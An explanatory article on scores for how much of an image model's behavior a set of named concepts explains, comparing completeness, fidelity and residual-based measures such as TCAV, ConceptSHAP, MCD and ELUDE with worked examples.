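# Measuring how much of a vision model's behavior a concept vocabulary explains

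## What it means for named concepts to explain a vision model

A concept vocabulary is a list of properties that a person can recognise in an image, such as "night", "wheel" or "partly hidden pedestrian". Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make trained models understandable to people, use such lists to describe what an image model responds to. They have also proposed several scores for how much of a model's behavior a list accounts for. These scores often give conflicting results, largely because they measure different things.

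A pedestrian detector marks the people in images from a car's camera. Suppose an engineer describes every pedestrian in a test set with ten attributes, such as night, rain, far from the car and hidden behind an object, and reports that these attributes explain 90% of the detector's behavior. She may mean that a rule built on the attributes gives the same result as the detector, found or missed, for 90% of the pedestrians. She may mean that the rule accounts for 90% of the variation in the detector's confidence, or that 90% of the missed pedestrians share some attribute that the found ones lack. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Even a rule that ignores the attributes can satisfy the first claim. If the detector finds 90% of all pedestrians, a rule that always returns "found" agrees with it 90% of the time.

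Detectors differ considerably in the share of pedestrians they find. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, examined six detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The weakest found 52% of the annotated pedestrians and the strongest 85%, so a rule that always predicts "found" would match their behavior at those same rates. Such a percentage means little without knowing what it is a percentage of and what a rule that uses no attributes would have scored. This matters when a manufacturer claims that a perception system works within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated road, weather and lighting conditions for which engineers designed it.

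### From pixels to a class score

An image reaches the model as an array of pixel values. The model passes these through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, the activations. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the last layer but one produces 2,048 of them. A final linear layer then computes a score for each class k, the logit:

logit_k = w_k · a + b_k

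Here a is the list of activations, w_k is a list of weights for the class, and b_k is a constant. A logit can be any number, and a final step converts logits into probabilities between 0 and 1. In a two-way choice, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4 to about 0.98, and a logit of 8 to more than 0.999. A detector does much the same for many candidate boxes and discards those whose confidence falls below a threshold. "The output" can therefore mean a logit, a probability, or the yes-or-no decision after thresholding.

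Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the image x into activations and g, the prediction head, turns those activations into the output. They define a concept as a function that assigns each image a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for degrees of presence.

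Under that definition, the function can come from labels or from the model. If a person or an automatic labeller marks each image as "night" or "not night", the concept is an attribute. The model's activations for one image are a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and any direction in that space gives the image a number, which is how far along the direction its point lies. A discovered concept is a direction, or a subspace of several directions, that an algorithm finds without labels. People may name it afterwards.

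A linear probe links a concept to the model's activations. The researcher runs a probe dataset of images labeled for the concept through the trained model and records the activations a. She then fits a weight vector w and a constant β so that w · a + β is positive for images with the concept and negative for images without it. The vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, is the concept vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, obtained such vectors from as few as 30 images found with a search engine. They also warned that even an arbitrary set of images yields a vector. A probe that works well on new images shows that the concept can be read from the activations, but this is not evidence that the head g uses it.

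### Outputs, accuracy, activations and errors

Researchers test whether a vocabulary accounts for a model's outputs by building a surrogate, a second function that predicts those outputs from the concepts alone. They then compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs. Comparing the predictions with the true labels would instead measure the surrogate's accuracy. The two comparisons are easy to confuse when the model is good, because its outputs mostly match the true labels.

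An invented example shows the difference between them. A classifier sorts 1,000 image crops, 500 of each kind, into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and gets 100 wrong. Two teams each fit a surrogate to the classifier, using different vocabularies of visible parts, such as "legs" and "wheel". They don't use the engineer's ten attributes because "child" already implies a pedestrian. Surrogate A also gets 100 crops wrong, but a different 100. Surrogate B gets 200 wrong, including the 100 the classifier got wrong.

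| | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with classifier | Classifier's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 90% | 80% | 0 of 100 |
| Surrogate B | 80% | 90% | 100 of 100 |

A is as accurate as the classifier, so it would get 1 on the completeness score, which rescales the accuracy recoverable from the concepts so that chance is 0 and the original model is 1. But A is useless to someone who wants to know when the classifier fails, because it returns the right label on every crop the classifier gets wrong.

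The activations are a third target, and a vocabulary can determine the output while describing almost none of the variation in them. Suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently across images, with variances of 99 and 1, and the head computes the logit from the second alone. A concept vector along the second activation captures 1% of the variance in the layer but determines the logit exactly, while a vector along the first captures 99% and carries no information about the logit.

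Kůr and colleagues used five different methods to compress the activations of a ResNet-50 into 5, 25 or 50 discovered concepts, then rebuilt the activations from the concepts and ran them through the original head. They prove that the resulting output error is at most L times the reconstruction error, where L is the most the head can magnify a change. The measured output error was about a quarter of this bound for activations just before the final layer, and about a tenth for activations one stage earlier. They found that most of the reconstruction error was in directions to which the head is insensitive. At the earlier stage, errors at different places in the image also partly cancelled out. Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees the original outputs, but the outputs can still be close to the original when reconstruction is poor.

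The engineer with the detector cares most about explaining its errors, and a single attribute can seem to explain them very well. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector on KITTI, another public set of driving scenes, missed 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of the visible ones. If we assume that one pedestrian in ten is largely hidden and the rest are visible, then out of 1,000 pedestrians the detector misses 27 of the 100 hidden ones and 27 of the 900 visible ones. Hidden pedestrians are nine times as likely to be missed, but the attribute does not apply to half of the pedestrians the detector misses.

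Attributes are also correlated. The hidden pedestrians in that test set were farther away on average, 16.9 metres against 13.2, so some misses that an engineer attributes to occlusion may be due to distance. Kuznietsov and colleagues faced the same problem and ranked their factors in three ways: by rank correlation with misses, by mutual information (which also detects relations that rise and then fall), and by their weight in a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees trained to predict from the attributes whether a detector would miss a pedestrian. In all three analyses, distance, apparent size and occlusion mattered most for the camera-based detectors, while weather and location mattered little. Detectors that use laser scans depended more on the pedestrian's speed and posture. These rankings are useful, but they don't show how many of the misses the attributes explain, because a forest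 that predicts nearly every miss and one that predicts few could produce the same order of importance.

An engineer also chooses how finely to divide each attribute. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) splits "hidden" into hidden by objects in the scene, by other pedestrians, and by both. It also separates foreground from background at 22 metres, a distance it derives from the braking of a car at 30 km/h. A vocabulary with only one word for "hidden" cannot express a difference between the three hidden cases, whatever surrogate an engineer fits to it.

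### Explained variance

Where the output is a number rather than a yes or no, the usual measure of agreement is explained variance:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the surrogate) / (variance of the model's output)

Suppose a model gives five crops the logits 4, 3, 1, −3 and −5. Their mean is 0 and their variance is (16 + 9 + 1 + 9 + 25) / 5 = 12. A surrogate matches four of them exactly but returns −1 for the third crop, where the model returns 1. Its squared error there is 4, so its mean squared error is 4 / 5 = 0.8 and R² = 1 − 0.8 / 12, or about 0.93. A surrogate that returns the average logit for every crop scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0, so the always-"found" rule gets no credit.

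R² has limitations, though. If a positive logit means "pedestrian", the surrogate in the example gives the wrong answer on one crop in five, the borderline one. R² also depends on the variance of the model's logits. On a set of night images where that variance is only 1, the same mean squared error of 0.8 gives an R² of 0.2. The result also changes depending on whether R² is computed on logits or probabilities. If a surrogate returns a logit of 4 where the model returns 8, the error is large in logits but less than two percentage points in probability.

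### Network Dissection and TCAV

Two older methods did much to establish the idea of describing a network by named concepts, and neither yields a number of this kind.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, asked whether single units in a network correspond to concepts. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled mostly pixel by pixel, and tested each unit against 1,197 concepts ranging from colors to whole scenes. For each unit and concept, they compared the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5% with the regions labelled with that concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and a layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts its units detect.

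An experiment by Bau and colleagues shows why the count of concepts is weak evidence about a network's behavior. They rotated a layer's activations, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, and the count fell by 80%. The rotation didn't change what the network could do, because the next step can undo it exactly. They concluded that interpretability, in their sense, is separate from discriminative power. They also noted that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden, so a low score may reflect a gap in Broden's list of concepts.

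Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, comes closer to the output. It starts from a concept vector v for, say, "striped", and asks of each zebra photograph whether a small step along v in the activations would raise the zebra logit. In symbols, the sensitivity for an image is the slope of the logit with respect to the activations, multiplied by v:

S(x) = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

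The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. To filter out meaningless vectors, the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random counterexamples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of S(x), as its inventors point out. A concept that slightly raises the zebra logit in every photograph therefore scores 1, the same as a concept that dominates the logit. The scores of several concepts also don't add up to a total, so they can't be used to calculate how much remains unexplained. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that the method shows whether a concept is related to a prediction, but that several concepts may be mildly related while the main one hasn't been found. Measuring how much is missing requires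 mapping the concepts back to the output, which a surrogate does.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and completeness

Researchers use the terms for these properties inconsistently. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations, and found that authors often use "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably. The use of "completeness" varies even more. Some authors treat it as part of fidelity, others treat it as a separate property, and a third group defines fidelity itself as capturing all the information in the model. Dembinsky and colleagues fold completeness into fidelity because correctness and completeness can hardly be evaluated separately in practice. For a concept vocabulary, though, the two seem separable. In the example above, "hidden" correctly accounts for many of the detector's misses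 but leaves out half of them, and that half can be counted.

Researchers who work on concepts use "completeness" in two senses. Kůr and colleagues define model completeness as how well the best possible head could recover the model's outputs from the concepts. Yeh and colleagues motivate their completeness score in a similar way, but their formula measures agreement with the true labels. Surrogates A and B show how much the two measures can differ.

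From here on, fidelity means how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the model's, and "completeness score" refers only to the rescaled accuracy. The explained fraction is the share of a model's predictions, or of the variance in its outputs or errors, that a vocabulary accounts for. "Faithfulness" appears only in discussions of papers that use the term, with the meaning each paper gives it.

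## The view that concepts explain a model if its answers can be recovered from them

Suppose an engineer tests a hundred concepts on a zebra classifier with TCAV and keeps the ten with the highest scores. A small step along any of the ten raises the zebra logit in most zebra photographs. She doesn't know whether the ten together determine the classifier's answer, or whether the answer depends mostly on something she never tested. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) raised this problem in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* and proposed a score to address it. They write that ten concepts with high TCAV scores "may still be very insufficient in understanding the predictions", and warn that concepts suggested by people may reflect what those people already believe about the model.

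The test applies to the whole vocabulary at once. A set of concepts is sufficient if someone who knew only how strongly each concept is present in an image could work out the model's answer. Two images with the same concept values must then get the same answer. If two pedestrians match on every attribute in the vocabulary but a detector finds only one of them, something outside the vocabulary made the difference, and no rule based on those attributes can predict both results. A sufficiency test can reveal such a gap without any assumption about how the concepts combine.

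### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues work with concepts discovered in the activations of one layer. Many layers of an image classifier preserve the rough spatial layout of the image. In VGG-16, an older classifier that takes 224 by 224 pixel images, the last convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid of locations with 512 activations each. Each location responds to a 164 by 164 pixel area of the image.

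At each location, the researchers take the dot product of the activations with each concept vector, which gives one number per concept. They set numbers below a threshold to 0, because a low value only means the concept is absent. They then rescale the numbers so that their squares add up to 1. With three concepts, a threshold of 0.2 and raw values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8, the result is 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The concept scores v(x) for an image are the numbers from all locations, so three concepts at the 49 locations in VGG-16 give 3 × 49 = 147 scores.

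To get from the concept scores back to an answer, Yeh and colleagues fit a map D, a small neural network with 500 hidden units, that turns the scores into a full set of activations. They then feed these activations to the model's own prediction head g. (In their notation the fitted map is g and the head is h.) Keeping the original head, instead of training a new classifier directly on the concept scores, makes the result depend on the model under study and leaves far fewer parameters to fit.

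The completeness score compares the accuracy of this surrogate with the accuracy of the model:

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_concepts is the highest accuracy that any map D can achieve when the head sees only D(v(x)), A_model is the accuracy of the original model, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Take a classifier for ten equally common classes, so that chance is 0.10. If the model is right on 0.90 of the images and the surrogate on 0.74, then

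η = (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80

The plain ratio 0.74 / 0.90 is 0.82, so the correction for chance hardly matters here. It matters much more with two classes, where chance is 0.50 and the same accuracies give (0.74 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Nobody can try every possible D, so the published scores use the one network the researchers trained. A different network could give the same concepts a different score. Other researchers have therefore replaced the discovered concepts with random ones to test how much of a high score comes from the fitted network.

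### Concepts that matter only in combination

Yeh and colleagues use a model that computes XOR to show why concepts should be tested as a whole set. Each of m concepts is present in half of the images, independently of the others, and the model outputs 1 if the number of concepts present is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose there are three concepts and an observer knows that the first two are present. The output is 0 if the third is absent and 1 if it is present, so the observer can only guess. The same holds for every other combination of the first two, so two of the three concepts recover the output half of the time, which equals chance and gives a completeness score of 0. Adding the third concept raises the score to 1.

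TCAV would probably miss all three concepts. Each one, when present, raises the answer in half of the images and lowers it in the other half, so its TCAV score would be near 0.5, where the method discards a concept. But the example also shows a weakness of the completeness score as a guide for building a vocabulary. If there were ten concepts instead of three, a list of nine correct ones would score 0, the same as a list of nine irrelevant ones. Real models are rarely this extreme, but a low score can still mean either that a list is poor or that it lacks one concept on which the others depend.

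To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who produced it together. They call the result ConceptSHAP. For concept i in a vocabulary of m concepts it is

s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i added) − η(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The same number comes from adding the concepts one by one in a random order, noting how much the completeness score rises when i joins, and averaging over all orders.

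Suppose "wheel" alone scores 0.5, "window" alone 0.4, and the two together 0.8. "Wheel" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if it comes second, so its ConceptSHAP value is the average, 0.45. "Window" adds 0.4 or 0.3, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.8, the score of the pair. In the XOR model, only the last concept added raises the score, so each of the m concepts gets 1/m.

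The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- The values add up to the completeness score of the whole set.
- Two concepts that always contribute equally get equal values.
- A concept that never changes the score gets 0.
- If researchers combine two completeness scores as a weighted sum, the values combine in the same way.

The price is computation, because a vocabulary of 53 concepts has about nine quadrillion subsets. Yeh and colleagues estimate the values by regression instead.

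### What the experiments found

Yeh and colleagues also developed a way to find concepts that score well. They train the concept vectors and the map D together to predict the labels. The training objective also rewards vectors that lie close to a group of similar image patches and penalises vectors that resemble one another.

Yeh and colleagues first tested their method on images for which they knew the relevant concepts. They drew images containing up to 15 kinds of colored shape and gave each image 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended on only five of the shapes through rules such as "shape 2 or shape 3 but not both". They then extracted five concepts with each of several methods. Twenty graduate students, eight for each method, looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and chose the shape that the patches had in common. The students identified all five relevant shapes from Yeh and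 colleagues' concepts. They identified an average of 3.9 from the concepts found by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance in the activations, and 3.0 from those found by ACE, an earlier method that groups patches by their activations and keeps the groups with the highest TCAV scores. The completeness of Yeh and colleagues' concepts stayed above 0.93 over a wide range of settings.

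The second test used photographs of 50 kinds of animal and a classifier with an accuracy of 0.90. The researchers asked for 70 concepts and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. The completeness score was above 0.9 over a wide range of settings, but much lower when they dropped the prediction term from the training objective. Several concepts were easy to name from their patches. One showed grass and was important for identifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which suggests that the classifier recognises these animals partly by their surroundings.

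In the most revealing test, Yeh and colleagues took a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, again with an accuracy of 0.90, and extracted four concepts with a completeness score of 0.97. Because chance accuracy is 0.50, this score corresponds to a surrogate accuracy of about 0.89. Two of the concepts respond to negative phrases and two to mostly positive ones. Their ConceptSHAP values are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to 0.90, but the first of the four conditions requires a sum of 0.97.

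The researchers then appended five typical phrases for one concept to every test review and recorded the average prediction, where 1 is positive. Without added phrases, the average was 0.516. Phrases for the first negative concept, such as "wasting my time", lowered it to 0.103, while phrases for the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept has the higher ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it helps with mildly negative reviews that the first concept misses. If so, a concept's importance for recovering answers depends on how many answers would be lost without it, which can differ from how strongly it changes any single answer.

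### True labels or the model's answers

Both accuracies in the formula measure how often predictions match the true labels. Surrogate A in the invented pedestrian example therefore scores 1, although it agrees with the classifier on only 80% of the crops and reproduces none of its errors.

A completeness score below 1 also doesn't determine how often the surrogate and the model agree. In the ten-class example, the model is right on 90% of the images and the surrogate on 74%. If the surrogate is right on every image that the model gets wrong, they agree on only 64% of the images. If it instead picks the same wrong class as the model on each of those images, they agree on 84%. The completeness score is 0.80 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the concepts account for all of the model's errors or none of them.

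This is more than a theoretical worry because researchers train D to predict the true label, which rewards D for correcting the model's mistakes whenever the concepts allow it. A surrogate could even become more accurate than the model and score above 1. Yeh and colleagues point out that one can leave the model out of the formula to measure how well concepts explain a dataset. That is useful for someone studying the dataset, but it also shows how far the formula is from measuring one model's behavior.

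The fix is to replace the true label with the model's answer. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) do this in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* and defend it with the example of a loan. Someone who wants to know how an applicant's profession affects a model's lending decisions doesn't need to know who later repaid. When the model's answers are the labels, A_model is 1, because its answers match the labels by definition.

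Feng and colleagues start from three axioms for any measure of how a concept affects a model:

- The measure is a sum of separate contributions from each image.
- Splitting an image into two with the same concept value and the same answer, and dividing its probability between them, changes nothing.
- The contribution of an image is high when the concept and the model's answer agree and low when they don't.

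The first two imply that the measure is an average over images. The third allows different choices. One is the average answer among images that show the concept, which measures whether the concept is sufficient for the answer. Another is the average presence of the concept among images with a positive answer, which measures whether the concept is necessary. For example, belonging to the cat family is necessary for being a Persian cat but not sufficient, since the animal could be a cheetah.

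With these measures they reduce the completeness score to a short formula in the simplest case. Let the model's answer f(x) be +1 or −1, and let there be a single concept c(x) that is also +1 (present) or −1 (absent). The best accuracy that any map can achieve from the concept is then

S = ½ + ½ × ( |E[f | c = +1]| × P(c = +1) + |E[f | c = −1]| × P(c = −1) )

where E[f | c = +1] is the average answer among images with the concept and P(c = +1) is the share of images that have it. The reason is that a surrogate with one binary concept can distinguish only two groups of images, and the best it can do is to return the majority answer in each.

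Suppose legs are visible in 500 of 1,000 crops, and a classifier answers "pedestrian" for 450 of those and for 100 of the rest. The average answers are (450 − 50) / 500 = 0.8 and (100 − 400) / 500 = −0.6, so S = ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.85. Counting gives the same result, since the majority answer in each group matches the classifier's answer for 450 + 400 = 850 crops. Correcting for chance gives a completeness score of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

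The formula removes the need to train a map and also exposes a problem with the correction for chance. Suppose a classifier answers "no pedestrian" for 90% of crops, whether or not the concept is present. Both average answers are −0.8 and S is 0.90. With chance at 0.50, the completeness score is 0.80, although the concept carries no information. The score drops to 0, the correct value, only if "chance" means always giving the most common answer. Readers of a completeness score for a model with unequal classes therefore need to know which baseline the researchers subtracted.

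The theorem covers one concept and two answers. The majority argument extends to several binary concepts, with one group of images for each combination of concept values. But ten concepts give 1,024 groups, and many may contain only one image or none.

Feng and colleagues also show why a model's answers are worth measuring separately from the labels. They trained two kinds of classifier, a logistic regression and a random forest, on photographs of 20 kinds of object, each with human labels for 64 concepts. Both were right 87% of the time, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown how their answers differed. Among the images each classified as "cat", the concepts "tail", "torso" and "leg" were more prominent for the random forest, and "eye" was more prominent for the logistic regression. For "chair", the random forest's answers followed the concept "leather" more closely than the true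 labels did.

### Concepts as subspaces, with a part left over

Another way to avoid using the true labels is to decompose the model's logit. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) does this for the last layer of activations, where only a linear step remains before the class scores. In MCD, a concept is a subspace that may span dozens of directions, so it can hold the different forms in which something like a car window appears in the activations.

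To find the subspaces, Vielhaben and colleagues take images of a class and collect the activations at every location. They group these activations with sparse subspace clustering, an algorithm that looks for sets of points in which each point is a combination of a few others. PCA within each group gives the main directions of the corresponding concept. The concepts found this way rarely fill the whole space of activations, so they add one more subspace, the residual, which contains every direction perpendicular to all the concepts.

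Concepts and residual together span the space, so there is exactly one way to write the activations a for an image as a sum of parts, one from each concept and one from the residual. The logit is linear in a, so it splits in the same way:

logit = w · a_1 + w · a_2 + … + w · a_residual + b

Each term is the contribution of one part, and the sum is exact for every image. In Vielhaben and colleagues' example of a police van, the five concepts roughly correspond to windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tires. The residual mainly covers the background and is the only part that lowers the logit.

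The exactness tells a reader nothing about the concepts, however. If the algorithm found no concepts at all, the residual would contain the entire activation vector and the sum would still be exact. What matters is how much of the logit falls to the residual, which has no name. Vielhaben and colleagues measure this with a completeness score of their own, based on the weights for one class:

η = 1 − |w_residual|² / |w|²

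Here w_residual is the part of the weight vector that lies in the residual. The score can be computed without labels or a fitted surrogate, but it doesn't account for how large the activations are in real images. For example, if a head has weights 2, 2 and 1 on three activations, where the first two are concepts and the third is the residual, the score is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. But for an image with activations 3, 1 and 6, the contributions are 6, 2 and 6, so the residual supplies 43% of the logit before the constant b is added.

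In practice the residual is often large. In their main comparisons, Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts only until the score reaches 0.5, which leaves half of the squared weight unexplained. They then count how many concepts different methods need to get that far, on average over ten ImageNet classes:

| Method for finding concepts | Concepts needed | Average dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
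| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| k-means clustering | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 |

They conclude that subspaces give more concise explanations, since PCA needs 30 times as many concepts. But five 44-dimensional concepts use more than 200 dimensions in total, while PCA uses about 147. The shorter list is better only if a person can understand a 44-dimensional concept as one thing.

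The size of the residual also depends heavily on the model. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", the score was 0.89 for a ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the same architecture trained with a newer procedure. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts for the newer network left more unexplained than three did for the older one, even though the newer network was slightly more accurate (84% against 80%). A completeness threshold that is easy to meet for one model may therefore be unattainable for its successor.

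Vielhaben and colleagues do not constrain the concepts to be readable, because they fear that doing so would make a model look more understandable than it is. In 2025, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, tested how well people could identify such concepts. They showed 41 people images with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to, with a few example images for each concept. With MCD's concepts, the participants chose correctly 31% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. They recognised about half of the concepts individually but had trouble telling them apart.

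Grobrügge and colleagues' own version, HU-MCD, starts with regions that make sense to people, using the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose tool for outlining objects, to cut each image into objects and parts. They run each region through the classifier with the rest of the image masked, then cluster the resulting activations as in MCD. Participants matched these concepts correctly 70% of the time. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20% overall, which probably raised all the figures, but the gap between the methods is too wide for this to explain.

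HU-MCD keeps the residual, so the sum remains exact. To test whether the concepts reflect the model's reasoning, Grobrügge and colleagues masked regions in order of importance and found that the classifier's accuracy fell faster than with MCD. They excluded the regions that best matched the residual because they assumed these carry little conceptual meaning. Even if that is true, these regions can still affect the classifier. The test therefore supports the ranking of the concepts but doesn't show how much the classifier depends on what the concepts leave out.

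### Bounds on what the concepts miss

Vielhaben and colleagues obtain an exact sum by keeping everything. Most methods for discovering concepts discard part of the activations, and Kůr and colleagues ask how much damage this can do to the output. They describe such methods with two functions. An encoder E turns the activations into concept values, and a decoder D turns the concept values back into activations. The surrogate is then g(D(E(h(x)))), where h and g are the two halves of the original model, as before. They define three errors, each a root mean square over images (the square root of the average squared difference):

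- Reconstruction error (RE) compares the original activations h(x) with the rebuilt ones.
- Fidelity error (FE) compares the original output with the surrogate's output.
- Model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest output error that any function of the concept values could achieve, whether or not it uses D or the original head.

In September 2026 they proved that these form a chain:

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

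L is the same factor as before, the most the head can magnify a change, and is called the head's Lipschitz constant. For a single linear logit, L is the length of the weight vector w.

The left-hand inequality holds because the surrogate is a function of the concept values. MCE is the error of the best such function, so it cannot exceed the surrogate's error. The right-hand inequality holds because, by the definition of L, the outputs for each image differ by at most L times the distance between the original and rebuilt activations. Squaring, averaging and taking the root preserve this bound.

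The layer in the earlier example has two activations, with variances of 99 and 1. If the logit equals the second activation, L is 1. A vocabulary that keeps only the first activation, and replaces the second with its average, then has a reconstruction error of 1 and a fidelity error of 1. One that keeps only the second has a reconstruction error of √99, or about 9.9, and a fidelity error of 0. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore favor the first vocabulary, even though it captures none of the variation in the logit.

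Yeh and colleagues had made a similar point about PCA, which minimises reconstruction error. They proved that PCA also maximises a version of their completeness score, but only under conditions they call extremely stringent, such as the head preserving all distances.

The difference between MCE and FE matters when the decoder is poor. If the encoder keeps the second activation but the decoder returns only half its value, FE is 0.5, while MCE is 0 because another function could double the value. Kůr and colleagues can therefore separate what the concept values contain from how well one decoder uses it, which is not possible with the score of Yeh and colleagues. In their ResNet-50 experiments, fitting new heads to the concept values reduced FE by at most about 9%. The original decoders were thus close to the best heads they could find, although no experiment can rule out a better one.

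The same experiments show that concept contributions can add up almost exactly to a surrogate's output and still explain the original model poorly. Kůr and colleagues calculated each concept's contribution to the logit of the predicted class, for example by setting the concept to 0 and recording the change. For the four methods with linear decoders, the contributions added up to the surrogate's logit with an error below 0.00002, but that logit differed from the model's by about 6 (root mean square). MCD avoids this discrepancy because its residual keeps what the reconstruction would otherwise lose, but the residual's share of the logit is then not attributed to any named concept.

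A guarantee of this kind covers only the average error over a chosen set of images, so the bound can be small even when errors on a few rare images are large. It also places no condition on what the concepts are. An encoder that copies all 2,048 activations of a ResNet-50, with a decoder that copies them back, satisfies the guarantee with zero error, and the resulting "vocabulary" is the network's own list of numbers. Kůr and colleagues write that their guarantees concern the recovery of outputs and that "the semantic meaning of concepts requires separate evaluation". The guarantees also do not establish that a person or another model could use the concepts to predict what the network will do.

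## The view that only human-labelled attributes count

Researchers name a discovered concept, as Kůr and colleagues describe, by looking at the images and image regions that activate its direction and deciding what these have in common. On a stricter view, a name chosen this way doesn't establish what the direction stands for, and the direction explains nothing until someone has established that. A sound measure would therefore use only labels that people gave to the images without consulting the model. A researcher would predict the model's answers from those labels and count whatever the labels don't predict as unexplained.

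Experiments on naming give this view some support. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from six image models and showed people the photographs that activated each direction most, with heatmaps of where it was active. Participants described each direction in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then scored the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same direction, with 1 meaning identical. The median score ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across the models. It was lowest for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, yet participants were more confident about DINOv2's directions than about any other model's, so people may feel sure of a name that is wrong.

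### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

An early attempt to measure what named concepts leave over came from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. They took 660 objects and parts from Broden, the labelled collection used in Network Dissection, and trained a linear probe to locate each one in a network's activations. This gave them a concept vector q for each object or part, which they rescaled to length 1. They then wrote the weight vector of a class k as a sum of concept vectors and a residual r:

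w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + … + s_n q_n + r

The weight of concept i in the class is s_i. The method adds one concept at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the shortest residual. As in MCD, multiplying both sides by an image's activations splits the logit in the same way, but here every part except the residual has a name from the start. For one photograph of a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3%, "table" 6.25% and the residual 40.2%.

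Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes, and conclude that most of the network's behavior lies outside the 660 concepts. They don't say whether this percentage is a share of the score or of the length of w_k. If it is a share of the length, the residual accounts for only 43% of the squared length, the quantity MCD's completeness score uses.

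They also allow only positive weights, because they consider the absence of a concept harder to understand than its presence. This can make the residual much larger. Suppose the weight vector w_k for "bedroom" is 3 times the unit vector for "bed" minus 4 times the unit vector for "sky", and the two unit vectors are perpendicular. Then w_k has length 5. With only positive weights, the method can use "bed" but not "sky", which leaves a residual of length 4, or 80% of the length of w_k. Allowing negative weights would reduce the residual to zero.

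Some of the named contributions are also hard to interpret. For one image that a VGG-16 correctly labelled "crosswalk", the concept "airplane" was among the main contributors. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the network may be right for the wrong reasons. But the "airplane" vector may also respond to something else, such as tarmac. Deriving the vector from human labels doesn't guarantee that it represents airplanes in a new image.

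### How ELUDE separates named from unnamed information

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using the labels themselves. Its surrogate receives a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes are present in an image. It predicts the class the model chose, whether or not that class is correct, so the result measures fidelity, not accuracy.

The surrogate has one weight for each combination of attribute and class. It adds up the weights of the attributes present and returns the class with the highest total. To find the weights, Ramaswamy and colleagues minimise

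Σ_i CE(ŷ_i, W_A · A(x_i)) + λ × |W_A|

where A(x_i) is the attribute list for image i, ŷ_i is the model's predicted class, W_A holds the weights and |W_A| is the sum of their absolute values. CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the surrogate gives a high probability to the model's answer. The second term makes every weight costly, so attributes that barely improve the fit end up with a weight of exactly 0. A larger λ gives a shorter list. The researchers chose λ near the point where longer lists stopped improving the fit much.

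In the simplest case, the model answers "indoors" or "outdoors" and only six attributes keep a nonzero weight. Sky (2.14), tree (1.44) and building (0.87) count towards outdoors, while floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) count towards indoors. A courtyard with sky, a tree, a floor and a wall scores 2.14 + 1.44 − 1.59 − 1.32 = 0.67. Ignoring any constant term, the score is positive, so the surrogate returns "outdoors".

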